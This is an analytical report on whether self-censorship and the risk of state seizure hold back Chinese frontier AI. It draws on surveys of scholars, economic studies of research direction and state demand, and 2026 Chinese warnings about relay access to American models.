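# Do self-censorship and the risk of state seizure hold back China's frontier AI?

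## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but the best American models have so far stayed ahead. Many observers attribute the gap to money or to US restrictions on exporting computer chips to China. Others attribute it to China's political system. They argue that researchers who fear punishment for what they say will also hold back in their technical work, and that founders who fear the state could take their company will attempt less. China would then struggle to match or overtake the best Western frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

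Self-censorship here means a person's choice not to say, publish or study something for fear of political punishment, without a direct order. Content rules, by contrast, are legal requirements on what a public AI service may output. They bind the company that runs a chatbot, but need not stop its engineers from arguing about how to train one. The risk of state seizure is a separate question about property, since a country could combine strict censorship with secure ownership. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish these three issues. Probe International's *Innovation under ideological control* (2026), for instance, moves from chatbots that refuse political questions to a general conflict between AI and a Leninist party-state.

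### The labs and the party-state

DeepSeek, founded in 2023 and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best known of the Chinese developers. Its managers have told potential investors that groundbreaking research comes before short-term revenue, Fortune (2026) reported. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and the startup Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019 and sells largely to state customers. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models. China has more developers than these five. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts at least seven that release formidable systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

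Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, describe a Communist Party that controls courts, banks, universities and the media and gives orders even to private firms. A 2017 state plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. According to Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, no group in the country can press for a different AI policy from outside the state's framework. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding described a less unified system in a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, with ministries, local governments and companies working against each other.

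Officials have many ways to steer a private lab without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists security reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. The state is also investing in labs. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, reported that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the government. The state's AI fund kept its voting rights while other investors in that round got none, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that they heard at an industry conference in Shanghai that central and local governments now seek shares in AI startups, and firms planning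 to expand abroad often resist.

### How fear of speaking could slow discovery

The parts of this claim come from essays, interviews and forum posts, many of them about something else. No founding text lays out the whole claim, so its strongest form combines two causal chains pieced together from these sources.

The first step in the self-censorship argument is that uncertainty discourages research. Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, argued in GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence* that researchers will explore less when they can't tell which questions are forbidden and the penalty for asking is very high. The vagueness matters as much as the penalty, because people who have to guess where the line is will stay much further from it than people who know.

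Most AI research has no obvious political content, so the argument depends on political caution spreading to technical work. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox* says that it does: "Habits of obedience, once learned, migrate." The essay accepts that a researcher who fears political error can still optimize an algorithm, but argues that such a researcher will over time become less willing to challenge accepted ideas of any kind. It adds that the most inventive people prefer to stay abroad. As evidence, it says that transformers (the design behind today's language models), diffusion models (which generate images) and deep reinforcement learning all came from outside China, and that Chinese firms then adapted and scaled them very quickly.

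That record fits the argument, but it would also fit a country that started later with less money. The essay itself contains some evidence against its thesis. It describes a long-standing bargain in which the Party allows scientists autonomy in technical subjects and demands obedience elsewhere. It credits Microsoft's Beijing research lab, which opened in 1998, with world-class work under those terms. If the bargain holds, habits of obedience may not spread to technical work. A commenter who has taught at a Chinese university made a similar point in a forum debate, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The commenter wrote that the list of banned topics is short and centers on criticism of the Party, and on Xi Jinping, Uyghurs, Tibet and Taiwan. The risks of AI are probably open to discussion.

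The other part of this chain is how officials handle bad news. In the *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, the two analysts describe a history of mismanaged crises in China and of "state-induced disaster amnesia" that spares officials a public backlash. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that an official who noticed a dangerous AI system would ignore it or patch it superficially, because nobody wants a reputation as a troublemaker. The post also raises the possibility that this assumption is jingoistic.

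Both of these worries are about accidents. The same reluctance would slow discovery only if it led lab staff to hide failed training runs or weak test results from their managers. That seems harder to sustain in AI than in, say, local government statistics, because outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it themselves.

### How fear of seizure could reduce ambition

The seizure chain is about incentives. Founders and investors put money and work into a project now for a reward that comes later, if at all. If the state might take that reward without compensation, fewer projects are worth starting.

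A little arithmetic makes the reasoning exact. Suppose a project succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *V*. After a success the state takes it with probability *q* and pays the owners a fraction *c* of its value. The owners can expect

*pV* × [1 − *q*(1 − *c*)].

To illustrate, with a one-in-five chance of seizure and no compensation (*q* = 0.2, *c* = 0), owners can expect only 80% of what they would without the risk, so the project's promised return has to be 25% higher to attract the same investor. But if officials take an interest only in technology that turns out to be important, *q* rises with *V*, and the discount is largest for the most ambitious projects. Full compensation (*c* = 1) removes the discount, at least for owners who care only about money. It therefore matters whether Chinese law requires compensation and whether officials pay it in practice.

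Guo and Xu come closest to stating this chain. They argue that an industrial revolution needs secure property rights, enforceable contracts, independent courts and private investors who take risks, and that Party rule undermines all of these. But they never discuss the seizure of an AI company, and they call compute arguably the most fundamental of AI's technical inputs. The Cairo Review does discuss seizure and describes it as unlikely outside a crisis. A state-owned lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power, so officials have a reason to leave ownership alone. They would probably first tighten licensing, demand access to models or restrict the models' use abroad. These measures can also reduce what owners earn, so the chain could hold without outright confiscation, provided founders and investors expect such losses and act on that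 expectation.

State subsidies and investment reduce how much private backers have to put in. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* (2026) notes that state-backed investors usually also bring customers and regulatory protection. A founder might reasonably see a state shareholder as a threat, as insurance against other parts of the state, or both.

### From matching the frontier to leading it

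The claim has changed as Chinese models have improved. In 2023 the search company Baidu launched a chatbot, Ernie Bot, with recorded rather than live demonstrations. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China watchers at the time thought censorship, by which they meant content rules, would almost certainly keep Chinese models from competing with Western ones. Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Also in 2023, Ding gave a commercial reason for the lag: the labs at Alibaba and Tencent had revenue targets to meet, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment.

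Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, published an early rebuttal in the South China Morning Post, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that censorship constrains little besides public chatbots. A Huawei model that monitors coal mines for hazards, for example, has no political output to censor. Regulators had also softened their draft rules on generative AI before issuing them, and employees at Chinese tech companies told Lu that they did not find the rules especially onerous. Lu argued that weak chips, a shortage of fundamental breakthroughs and the loss of top researchers to the United States would hold China back more than censorship.

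Lu's argument counters the claim about content rules better than the claim about self-censorship. The Daily Economy attributes two of the three obstacles on that list, the missing breakthroughs and the departing researchers, to political control. The two sides accept much of the same evidence but explain it differently.

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Party leaders began to invite AI developers to high-level meetings. A year later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said China was only months behind (TechCentral.ie, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that by July Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was rapidly closing the remaining gap. The prediction that censorship would keep Chinese models from competing had failed. Skeptics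 now doubt whether China can make new advances first. Guo and Xu compare DeepSeek to Sputnik, a real achievement in a system that could not produce a steady series of them. Hassabis saw a lack of scientific breakthroughs and attributed it to mindset.

A lab matches the frontier when it reaches a level of capability that someone else has already shown to be possible, and leads when it reaches one first, often by an unproven method. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that is behind can go a long way by adopting foreign technology, with the state playing a large role. A lab that is catching up knows roughly what to build, but at the frontier it has to choose among ideas that mostly fail, so a reluctance to take risks would do more damage there.

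Some of China's leading researchers describe their field in almost these terms. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a January 2026 summit in Beijing at which Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, said that people in China still prefer safer problems. He said Chinese teams can usually reproduce a proven method within months, but few people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows what will succeed. Yao blamed the economic and business environment and culture, and added that much of the difference may come from a later start. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Qwen, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that optimistic.

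Neither of them mentioned politics. This is only limited evidence against the claim, because speakers at a public event in Beijing would have good reason not to mention political fear even if they thought it important. They were frank about China's weaknesses in other respects, though, and Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told the same audience that the gap with America might be widening.

Fear of speaking should mainly hurt original work, so a lab could still catch up despite it. Fear of seizure should hurt catching up as well, because a large training run is expensive whether or not the idea behind it is new. Fast imitation by privately funded labs is therefore stronger evidence against the seizure chain than against the self-censorship chain.

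### Four tests

Either chain breaks if any one of its links fails, so each has to pass the same four tests.

| Test | Fear of speaking | Fear of seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the constraint real? | Authorities punish researchers for speech or unwelcome findings | Law or practice lets the state take technology without fair payment |
| Does it reach AI labs? | Cases or testimony come from AI researchers, not only from historians or journalists | Officials have acted against AI developers, or imposed terms on them |
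| Does it change behavior? | Researchers drop topics, withhold papers or hide problems | Founders move abroad, sell early or stay small; investors demand a discount |
| Does the change affect capability? | Labs produce fewer original methods than others with similar compute and experience | Labs train weaker models because political risk has cost them money |

Evidence for one row does not count as evidence for the next. The arrest of a human rights lawyer shows that China punishes speech, but we can infer little from it about how engineers at Moonshot choose their experiments. A founder may move to Singapore because of political risk at home, American restrictions, or where customers are.

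The effect on capability is the hardest to establish, because other causes would produce similar evidence. Lin estimated that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, and said that serving customers uses up most of what Chinese teams have. A lab that short of compute will attempt few risky experiments, however free its staff feel. Similarly, a shortage of private capital does not by itself show that investors fear Beijing, because the United States has barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025.

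Comparisons can separate some of these causes. If a lack of chips explains the shortage of original work, the shortage should shrink as Chinese labs get more chips, and it should be about as large in politically safe fields as in sensitive ones. If fear explains it, researchers should become more adventurous when they move abroad, even to places with no more compute. If the threat of seizure matters, private funding should fall after the state moves against a company, and it should fall most for firms with technology that officials would most want to control.

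## What do Chinese AI researchers avoid saying or studying?

Most of the evidence on self-censorship in China comes from universities and from people who teach or study politics, history and law. It shows fairly well how fear of speaking spreads without direct orders. The evidence is much weaker on whether that fear reaches the people who train AI models, whose work officials have less reason to police.

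### How people learn to keep quiet

Self-censorship starts with vague rules. In 2013, academics in China reported that their universities had told them not to discuss seven subjects in class, including civil society, judicial independence and the Party's past mistakes. In 2018, the Ministry of Education told every university to list the conduct that breaches a teacher's "professional ethics", according to Jiang's *Academic Freedom in China*. The lists made the rules more specific, but a charge of bad morals can still cover almost anything. One university accused a professor of "evil thoughts" and suspended her classes because she had told students that China should keep its promises to Hong Kong.

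Universities recruit students to report on their teachers, and reward them with money, book costs or credit toward joining the Party. Many classrooms also have cameras. Administrators fear being blamed for ignoring a report, so they have reason to act on it whether or not it is true, and a teacher who argues back may only make things worse. Punishment can deter people even when it is rare. One university demoted a teacher of constitutional law from professor to lecturer after he commented privately on Xi Jinping's amendment of the constitution. Colleagues can learn from such cases what to avoid, and some advise each other on where the red line might be.

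Both of these professors told Jiang that they now protect themselves by teaching perfunctorily, for instance by reading from the textbook. Four other Chinese professors on the mainland, whose students had not reported them, mostly said the system did not trouble them. One explained that professors who know about the recording don't say anything they don't need to. People who have absorbed the limits this thoroughly may sincerely say they feel no pressure, so surveys probably understate it.

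Jiang interviewed only ten people, by phone in early 2021. Three of them taught in Hong Kong or Macau, and none worked in science or engineering. Jiang adds, on anecdotal evidence, that the sciences suffer much less because their teachers seldom touch a forbidden subject. But one university disciplined a science and engineering professor after a student reported the professor for comparing Chinese and Japanese people in class, a comparison unrelated to science or engineering.

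The Party also has a reason to leave technical discussion alone. In *Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School argues that the Party never aimed for total censorship, partly because China needed some openness to catch up in science and technology.

### What scholars of China change

A researcher can self-censor by declining to comment in public, picking a safer topic, rewording or withholding a paper, or hiding bad results from a superior. Some of these do much more harm than others. The best surveys mainly cover the choice of topics and wording, and their respondents are people who study China from abroad.

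For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), Greitens and Truex emailed 1,967 scholars based outside mainland China in 2018 and received 562 complete answers. About 9% said that in the previous ten years Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning. Two-thirds thought their own research was sensitive, although roughly the same share had never had any direct indication that it was. Warnings went to a colleague (12%) more often than to the researcher (9%). One respondent wrote about the border between safe and unsafe topics: "you only know when you have crossed it".

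*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the survey for China scholars in Japan in March 2025. Of the 574 people surveyed, 362 gave valid answers, a much higher response rate than the original survey's. About half of the respondents worked in the humanities.

| What scholars had done because of political sensitivity | Greitens and Truex: all | Anthropologists | Economists | Ito and colleagues: all |
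|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described a project in different words | 48.9% | 65.1% | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| Moved a project toward something less sensitive | 23.7% | 39.5% | 3.5% | 13.8% |
| Dropped a project | 15.5% | 27.9% | 17.8% | 10.5% |

Only 28 economists answered the 2018 survey, so one answer shifts their figures by almost four percentage points. Still, scholars' experiences varied a great deal by subject in both surveys. In Japan, people who did fieldwork ran into trouble more often, while scholars of literature and philosophy reported little interference. AI engineering is even further from the subjects that worry the censors.

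Fear also spread well beyond the scholars who had been threatened or detained themselves. Only 3% of Ito and colleagues' respondents reported physical threats or temporary detention, but 32% said the detention of other scholars had influenced their choice of topic at least somewhat. Of those who supervised graduate students, 43% had asked a student to take political sensitivity into account or to reconsider a topic. Respondents also described warnings about poverty, feminism and the environment, which suggests that a topic can become sensitive after a student has chosen it.

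When Greitens and Truex asked scholars what affected research and publications, 20% called political pressure from China very important, compared with 35% for funding and 41% for tenure, promotion and other pressures of the discipline. Many respondents thought it acceptable not to write a newspaper op-ed, but everyone who discussed changing a finding objected to it. A scholar who avoids commenting on Xinjiang may therefore still be entirely honest about data.

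These percentages can't simply be applied to engineers in China. An engineer in Hangzhou is more exposed to the Chinese state than a historian in Tokyo, but works on a much less sensitive subject, and it isn't clear from the surveys which difference matters more. The surveys may also be out of date. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex described repressive incidents at the time of the 2018 survey as "rare but real". Ito and colleagues report Truex's view that long fieldwork in China has since become nearly impossible. They also cite a 2025 article by Leng and Plantan, which found that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers all lead scholars inside China to censor themselves.

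### What scientists inside China complain about

A survey of science and engineering faculty is more relevant to AI, but it dates from 2016. For *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*, Han and Appelbaum (2018) emailed more than 18,000 faculty addresses at 25 leading Chinese universities and got 731 completed surveys, a response rate of 4%. They asked an open question about the challenges facing research in China, and 466 people gave usable answers. The most common were short-term thinking (37%), funding (33%) and excessive bureaucratic or government intervention (31%).

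The 31% includes people who complained of pressure to follow official ideology, but also people annoyed by administrators who don't understand research or by government limits on the number of PhD students, so it is not a measure of political fear. One respondent at Peking University said the damage to academic freedom came mainly from excessive academic competition and the influence of the mainstream, not from politics. Of the 443 people who suggested improvements, 45% wanted less intervention and more freedom, while only 4% proposed political or social reform. Perhaps few of them wanted political reform, or perhaps few were willing to ask for it in a survey run from California. Han and Appelbaum found few differences between early and late respondents, but we can't learn much from that comparison about people who were too afraid to answer at all.

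Follow-up interviews with 40 of these scientists, some of them in computer science, help clarify what they meant. *Challenges to China's Academic STEM Research Ecosystem* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 18 of the 21 interviewees who discussed the education ministry's control over research thought it excessive. Eight raised academic freedom, and only one of them was content with the freedom they had. The complaint was that funding decides what people study. A professor in Guangzhou said that big national projects follow government priorities, so a change in priorities can end a researcher's funding. But 14 interviewees considered the country's main natural science fund open and transparent, and five credited strong state control with rapid improvements in research quality.

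Funding can narrow the range of research as much as fear does, but it works differently. It would also tend to help China's AI effort, because the state has made AI a priority and its grants can draw researchers into machine learning.

These interviews took place in 2015 and 2016, long before the current models. No comparable survey of scientists inside China from 2023 to 2026 appears to exist, and one would be hard to run. Almost half of Han and Appelbaum's first emails bounced, probably because of China's internet filtering. One professor turned Jiang down because her university required staff to report any exchange with people overseas, and she expected approval to be hard to get. The more recent evidence on AI researchers is anecdotal. In *Prestige vs progress*, Chen describes an AI researcher who left a well-paid job at a technology company for an elite university and now spends less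 than a third of his time on research. The researcher blames other duties, such as supervising student projects.

### What AI scientists say in public

The debate about AI is quieter in China than in the United States. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, against 35% in the United States. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), warns against taking this apparent optimism at face value. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticized state surveillance and a planned national internet ID, authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island". People can complain about scams and lost jobs, but China has no independent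 unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to turn those complaints into organized pressure.

Wang sees the same caution among founders, who have learned from cases such as Jack Ma's to leave big questions to the state. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. The head of Unitree, a robot maker, tells every interviewer that he builds humanoid robots because they make money. Founders might also have commercial reasons to say little.

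Wang makes a good case that Chinese people can't organize against the state's plans for AI. But the censored opinions Wang cites are about surveillance, policy and AI's effects on society. None of the examples involves an engineer who got into trouble for a view about how to build a model.

Senior Chinese scientists also discuss catastrophic risk quite freely. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them over several years. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous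 abilities. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, told a 2022 conference that people had already lost control of AI systems while they were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

The essay says such statements are unlikely to be meant to reassure foreigners, since many of the speeches were in Chinese, at events in China with entirely Chinese audiences. It also describes some of the ideas as muddled, as if nobody had argued with them very hard. That would fit the claim that political caution makes people less willing to challenge one another, but muddled ideas would probably also be common in any small, young field.

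The Chinese state has endorsed some discussion of extreme AI risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a document in which China's main cybersecurity standards committee tells AI providers to be careful with models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. In February 2025, a group of well-connected experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a few scientists who began to worry about these risks in the late 2010s. Attention abroad, including invitations to the 2023 AI summit in Britain, helped make the subject respectable in China. The association mostly represents China internationally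 and does not test Chinese models itself.

So the freedom to discuss catastrophic risk has limits, but it covers much of what a safety researcher would want to study. Huang could sign a call for a pause, although if Wang is right, nobody in China could have built an independent organization to campaign for one.

Lab leaders are also willing to say that they are behind. Lin Junyang of Qwen and Tang Jie of Z.ai both said so at the Beijing summit in January 2026, where there was no visible pressure to be optimistic. Economists seem less free to be pessimistic. Some whom Ito and colleagues surveyed worried about an official campaign that encourages optimistic assessments of China's economy.

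However, the speakers kept to politically safe explanations, such as scarce compute and a late start. The articles about foreign AI tools and the "AI island" pointed to government policy instead, and censors removed them. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that Chinese researchers can safely say China is behind and give most of the reasons, as long as they leave out the Party's own decisions.

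### Which silences could weaken a model

Avoiding the subject of Tiananmen barely hinders a training team, because it doesn't affect how the team filters its data or divides work among its chips. Silence about surveillance doesn't make a model worse at mathematics, though it can seriously harm the people under surveillance.

There is little sign that fear keeps Chinese AI researchers out of whole technical areas, though self-censorship could matter more if it did. They can study even AI deception and loss of control, which might sound sensitive to an official. Some may well avoid questions close to politics, such as how surveillance systems fail or how a model's political answers change with its training, but few of these questions are central to building a more capable model. None of these studies documents an AI paper that researchers withheld out of political fear.

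Hidden failures could do much more damage. A lab usually tries out changes on small models, keeps the ones that seem to help, and then commits a large share of its chips to one big training run. If an engineer conceals that a small test went badly, or a manager tells a sponsor that a stalled run is going well, the lab may use months of compute on a design that someone already knew was flawed. This would hurt Chinese labs more than their American rivals, because Chinese labs have fewer chips. Outsiders can't detect these wasted runs by testing the released model.

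Chinese institutions give people reasons to hide bad results. Officials' careers depend on meeting measurable targets, and Bequelin mentions data manipulation as one way they get around them. In Han and Appelbaum's survey, a respondent at Fudan University said that people fabricate or plagiarize papers to pass their annual reviews, and 9% of those who answered the open question raised academic misconduct. But these respondents were mostly describing pressure to publish and win grants, which can produce false results even without political fear.

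Engineers at a private lab probably have less reason to hide failures, because their managers want a working model and neither gains much by pretending that a failed run succeeded. The danger of concealment should be greater where the state is a customer or shareholder, and it now has a stake even in DeepSeek. But no survey, leaked document or first-hand account appears to show staff at a Chinese AI lab hiding a technical failure for fear of political punishment. The candor at the Beijing summit is weak evidence that they don't, since leaders who admit in public that they are behind can presumably hear it from their own staff. Still, admitting a national gap that anyone can measure is easier than telling a state investor that its money went into a failed run.

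## Does political control slow technical research?

Surveys can show which topics scholars avoid, but not whether avoiding them makes their work worse. A few economists and management researchers have tried to measure this by studying cases where political control changed for some people in China but not for others. Their results are mixed. Blocking Google narrowed the range of ideas that inventors drew on, and powerful department heads pulled professors toward the heads' own research topics. But police contracts led facial-recognition firms to release more software.

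### Access to foreign ideas

On June 1, 2014, the Chinese authorities suddenly blocked Google's search engine and all its related services. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, treated the block as a natural experiment. They took patents that inventors living in China had filed with the US patent office, and matched them with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, who could still use Google. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the neighbors from the change in China:

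effect = (China after − China before) − (neighbors after − neighbors before).

If inventors across the region were becoming more specialized anyway, that trend cancels out, and what remains is whatever happened only in China.

After China blocked Google, inventors there drew on technologies and ideas closer to those they already knew, and their inventions had less economic value. Researchers could still reach much of the same knowledge through specialist sites and databases, but Zheng and Wang argue that Google had helped them find and absorb work from unfamiliar fields, as well as saving them time. The effect was weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask a colleague instead, and stronger in fields close to basic science.

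The subtraction can't remove the effects of other changes that began around mid-2014 and affected Chinese inventors but not their neighbors. Google had also been losing users in China since it gave up its local site in 2010, so the study may understate the value of unrestricted search. The result also has little to do with self-censorship, because these inventors would have lost access to Google however freely they spoke.

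Scientists complained about the blocks at the time. China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, quoted an academic who said it was very difficult to lead the world in research without knowing what other countries had achieved. The blocks probably hurt AI researchers less than most scientists, because people in the field usually post their papers and much of their code online for free. Yao Shunyu's remark that Chinese teams can reproduce a proven method within months also suggests that they can read the papers.

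The best American models are harder to reach, but mainly because American companies restrict access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the maker of Claude, officially serves users in mainland China, as the reporter Ben Jiang notes in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026). Anthropic also forbids people and companies in China to use its products. According to AFP's *China warns of security backdoor in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), users can sometimes get around the ban with a proxy service or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

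Many of them use a relay service, or transfer station, which passes their requests to the American model and accepts Chinese currency. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found these services advertising openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram. Some sold access to Claude for a tenth of the official price by collecting free credits through mass-registered accounts, splitting one subscription among dozens of users, or paying with stolen credit cards. Chinese AI labs also use relays, along with foreign cloud providers, according to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026).

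### The 2026 warnings against foreign models

In 2026 the Chinese government began to warn people about these workarounds. In a June 8 notice on AI relay stations (2026), the Ministry of State Security said that some operators store users' data without proper encryption and sell it to other developers for training. The ministry also said that some pass off cheap models as expensive ones, plant malicious code, or send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose state secrets.

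But the ministry didn't ban relays. It acknowledged that they fill a gap in the market, and advised people to choose licensed platforms, remove sensitive details from their requests and change their passwords regularly. It also gave a telephone number for reporting anyone who uses a relay to steal state secrets, which might deter an engineer at a sensitive company more than the advice would.

A month later the industry ministry warned against some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which developers in China use widely. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ministry said versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send a user's data to a remote server without consent, and told people to uninstall or upgrade them. Anthropic told AFP that the mechanism was meant to prevent abuse. Alibaba went further and ordered its staff to stop using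 Anthropic's tools from July 10. But Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of trying to copy its models, so Alibaba had its own reasons for the order.

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's infrastructure. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

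Later in September, Markovic (2026) reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the relays were still helping people in China hide their identity. The number of relays is uncertain, since the headline gives 80,000 and the summary only "over 10,800". The warnings therefore seem to have made foreign models riskier to use, especially for employees of large companies, without cutting off access to them. TechRadar suggests that restrictions may follow.

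Nobody appears to have measured how the warnings affected research. Jiang reports that Chinese developers still want American models because those models write better code, so losing access would slow some engineers down. A lab that uses a relay to compare its new model with Claude will also overestimate how close it is to the frontier if the relay has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

### Pressure on the choice of topics

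Department heads at Chinese universities control money and promotions, and can dismiss people without a review of their academic merit. In *Power and the Direction of Research*, Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022) asked whether professors change what they study when a new head arrives. They collected the publications of 42,395 social scientists at 109 leading universities from 1990 to 2019. For each year, they compared the wording of a professor's new abstracts with every abstract the head had published so far, and used the closest match as the professor's score.

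The score rose by about 7% when a new head took office and stayed higher for at least four years. It had not been rising beforehand, so the universities weren't just choosing heads whose interests the department had already begun to share. New heads in other disciplines at the same university had no such effect, and neither did new heads in the same discipline at other universities. Professors also didn't move toward the work of colleagues who won a prestigious national award. They seem to have been trying to please the person who controlled their careers rather than following a fashion. However, the score depends only on the closest match, so a professor could raise it with one well-chosen paper and leave the rest of their research unchanged.

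The effect on the research depended on how productive the head was. Citations fell when a less productive scholar replaced a more productive one as head, and rose when the opposite happened. The change came entirely from the papers that most resembled the head's own work. But professors shifted their research much further toward the work of less productive heads than toward that of more productive ones.

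Several results suggest that politics played a part, as well as ordinary deference to a boss. Communist Party secretaries who had published research drew professors toward their own topics about three times as strongly as academic heads did, although that estimate is imprecise. After a university removed someone for their political views, the influence of its academic heads also grew in every discipline. This is probably the best available evidence that punishing one person's speech can make other researchers more deferential.

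In Singapore, where universities follow British and American models, Acemoglu and colleagues found no shift, though they studied only 17 departments. One party has governed Singapore since independence, so the difference may have more to do with how universities are run than with whether a country is a democracy.

Deans can also benefit from their power without choosing anyone's research topic. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, found that economists published 0.7 more articles a year after becoming deans. They wrote the extra articles with colleagues at the same university, and these articles were more likely to fall outside the dean's earlier field. The deans therefore seem to have joined their colleagues' research instead of redirecting it. The increase was smaller at top universities and in leading journals.

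### What state demand pays for

The state can also speed up research. A police force that buys facial recognition gives the seller money and often access to huge numbers of faces and identity records. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. Firms can also use what they learn from such data to improve the products they sell to shops or banks.

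Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured this effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, 1,095 of which had won at least one contract from the police or another public security agency. They then looked at what happened after a firm's first contract from a place with above-median recent political unrest, where the police were most likely to be buying the technology for political control.

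Within two years, such a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were commercial, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms that later won contracts had not been releasing software any faster beforehand. Beraja and colleagues also found that police contracts led to significantly more software than contracts from public bodies such as hospitals, banks and schools in places with similar levels of unrest. Unrest might be more common in booming cities, where firms would have grown anyway, so the researchers repeated the test using only unrest predicted from the weather and got similar results. Firms without contracts did not appear to lose out.

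These results are strong, but the measure is modest. It counts new programs and major upgrades that firms registered with the government, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as "micro-inventions". The comparison shows that police contracts helped some Chinese firms more than other contracts did. Because all of the firms were in China, it can't show whether the whole industry would have done better or worse under a freer government. The same technology also made it harder for the people under surveillance to protest.

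These findings can all be true, because researchers need several things and a government can take away one while supplying another. In 2015, for example, an engineer at a facial-recognition company might have lost the use of Google to look for ideas in unfamiliar fields, but gained access to millions of police photographs. The company's search for ideas would have narrowed, but it might well have released more software than before, most of it variations on its existing products.

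State demand also favors some fields over others. Police contracts help facial recognition companies, but not sociologists who have to work around a new dean. None of these studies estimates the net effect on Chinese research as a whole.

### Can authoritarian systems innovate?

The older view in economics is that autocracies mostly can't innovate at the frontier. Rulers have reason to fear new technology and economic growth, because both can weaken their hold on power, and inventors may fear seizure by the state. Acemoglu and colleagues add that original research needs people who are free to try unconventional ideas, and that control from above discourages that. They wrote in 2022 that even in AI, few breakthroughs were coming from Chinese universities or companies.

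Large exceptions to the idea that political control slows research include Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. In an earlier version of their paper, Beraja and colleagues say autocracy and innovation can support each other under two conditions: the technology must strengthen the ruler, and the ruler's demand for it must lead to advances in other uses. They also suggest that a government that depends on AI has a reason to leave its inventors' property alone, which would reduce the fear of seizure.

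William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), question the older view that liberal democracies have a creative advantage, which they say is "not well supported by evidence". They argue that different cultures are creative in different ways and that China's reputation for copying is exaggerated.

Hannas and Chang are right that the evidence is thin, because there are few large, technologically advanced autocracies to study, and these differ from democracies in wealth, education and many other ways. But weak evidence for an advantage doesn't show that none exists, and Hannas and Chang offer a judgment without new measurements.

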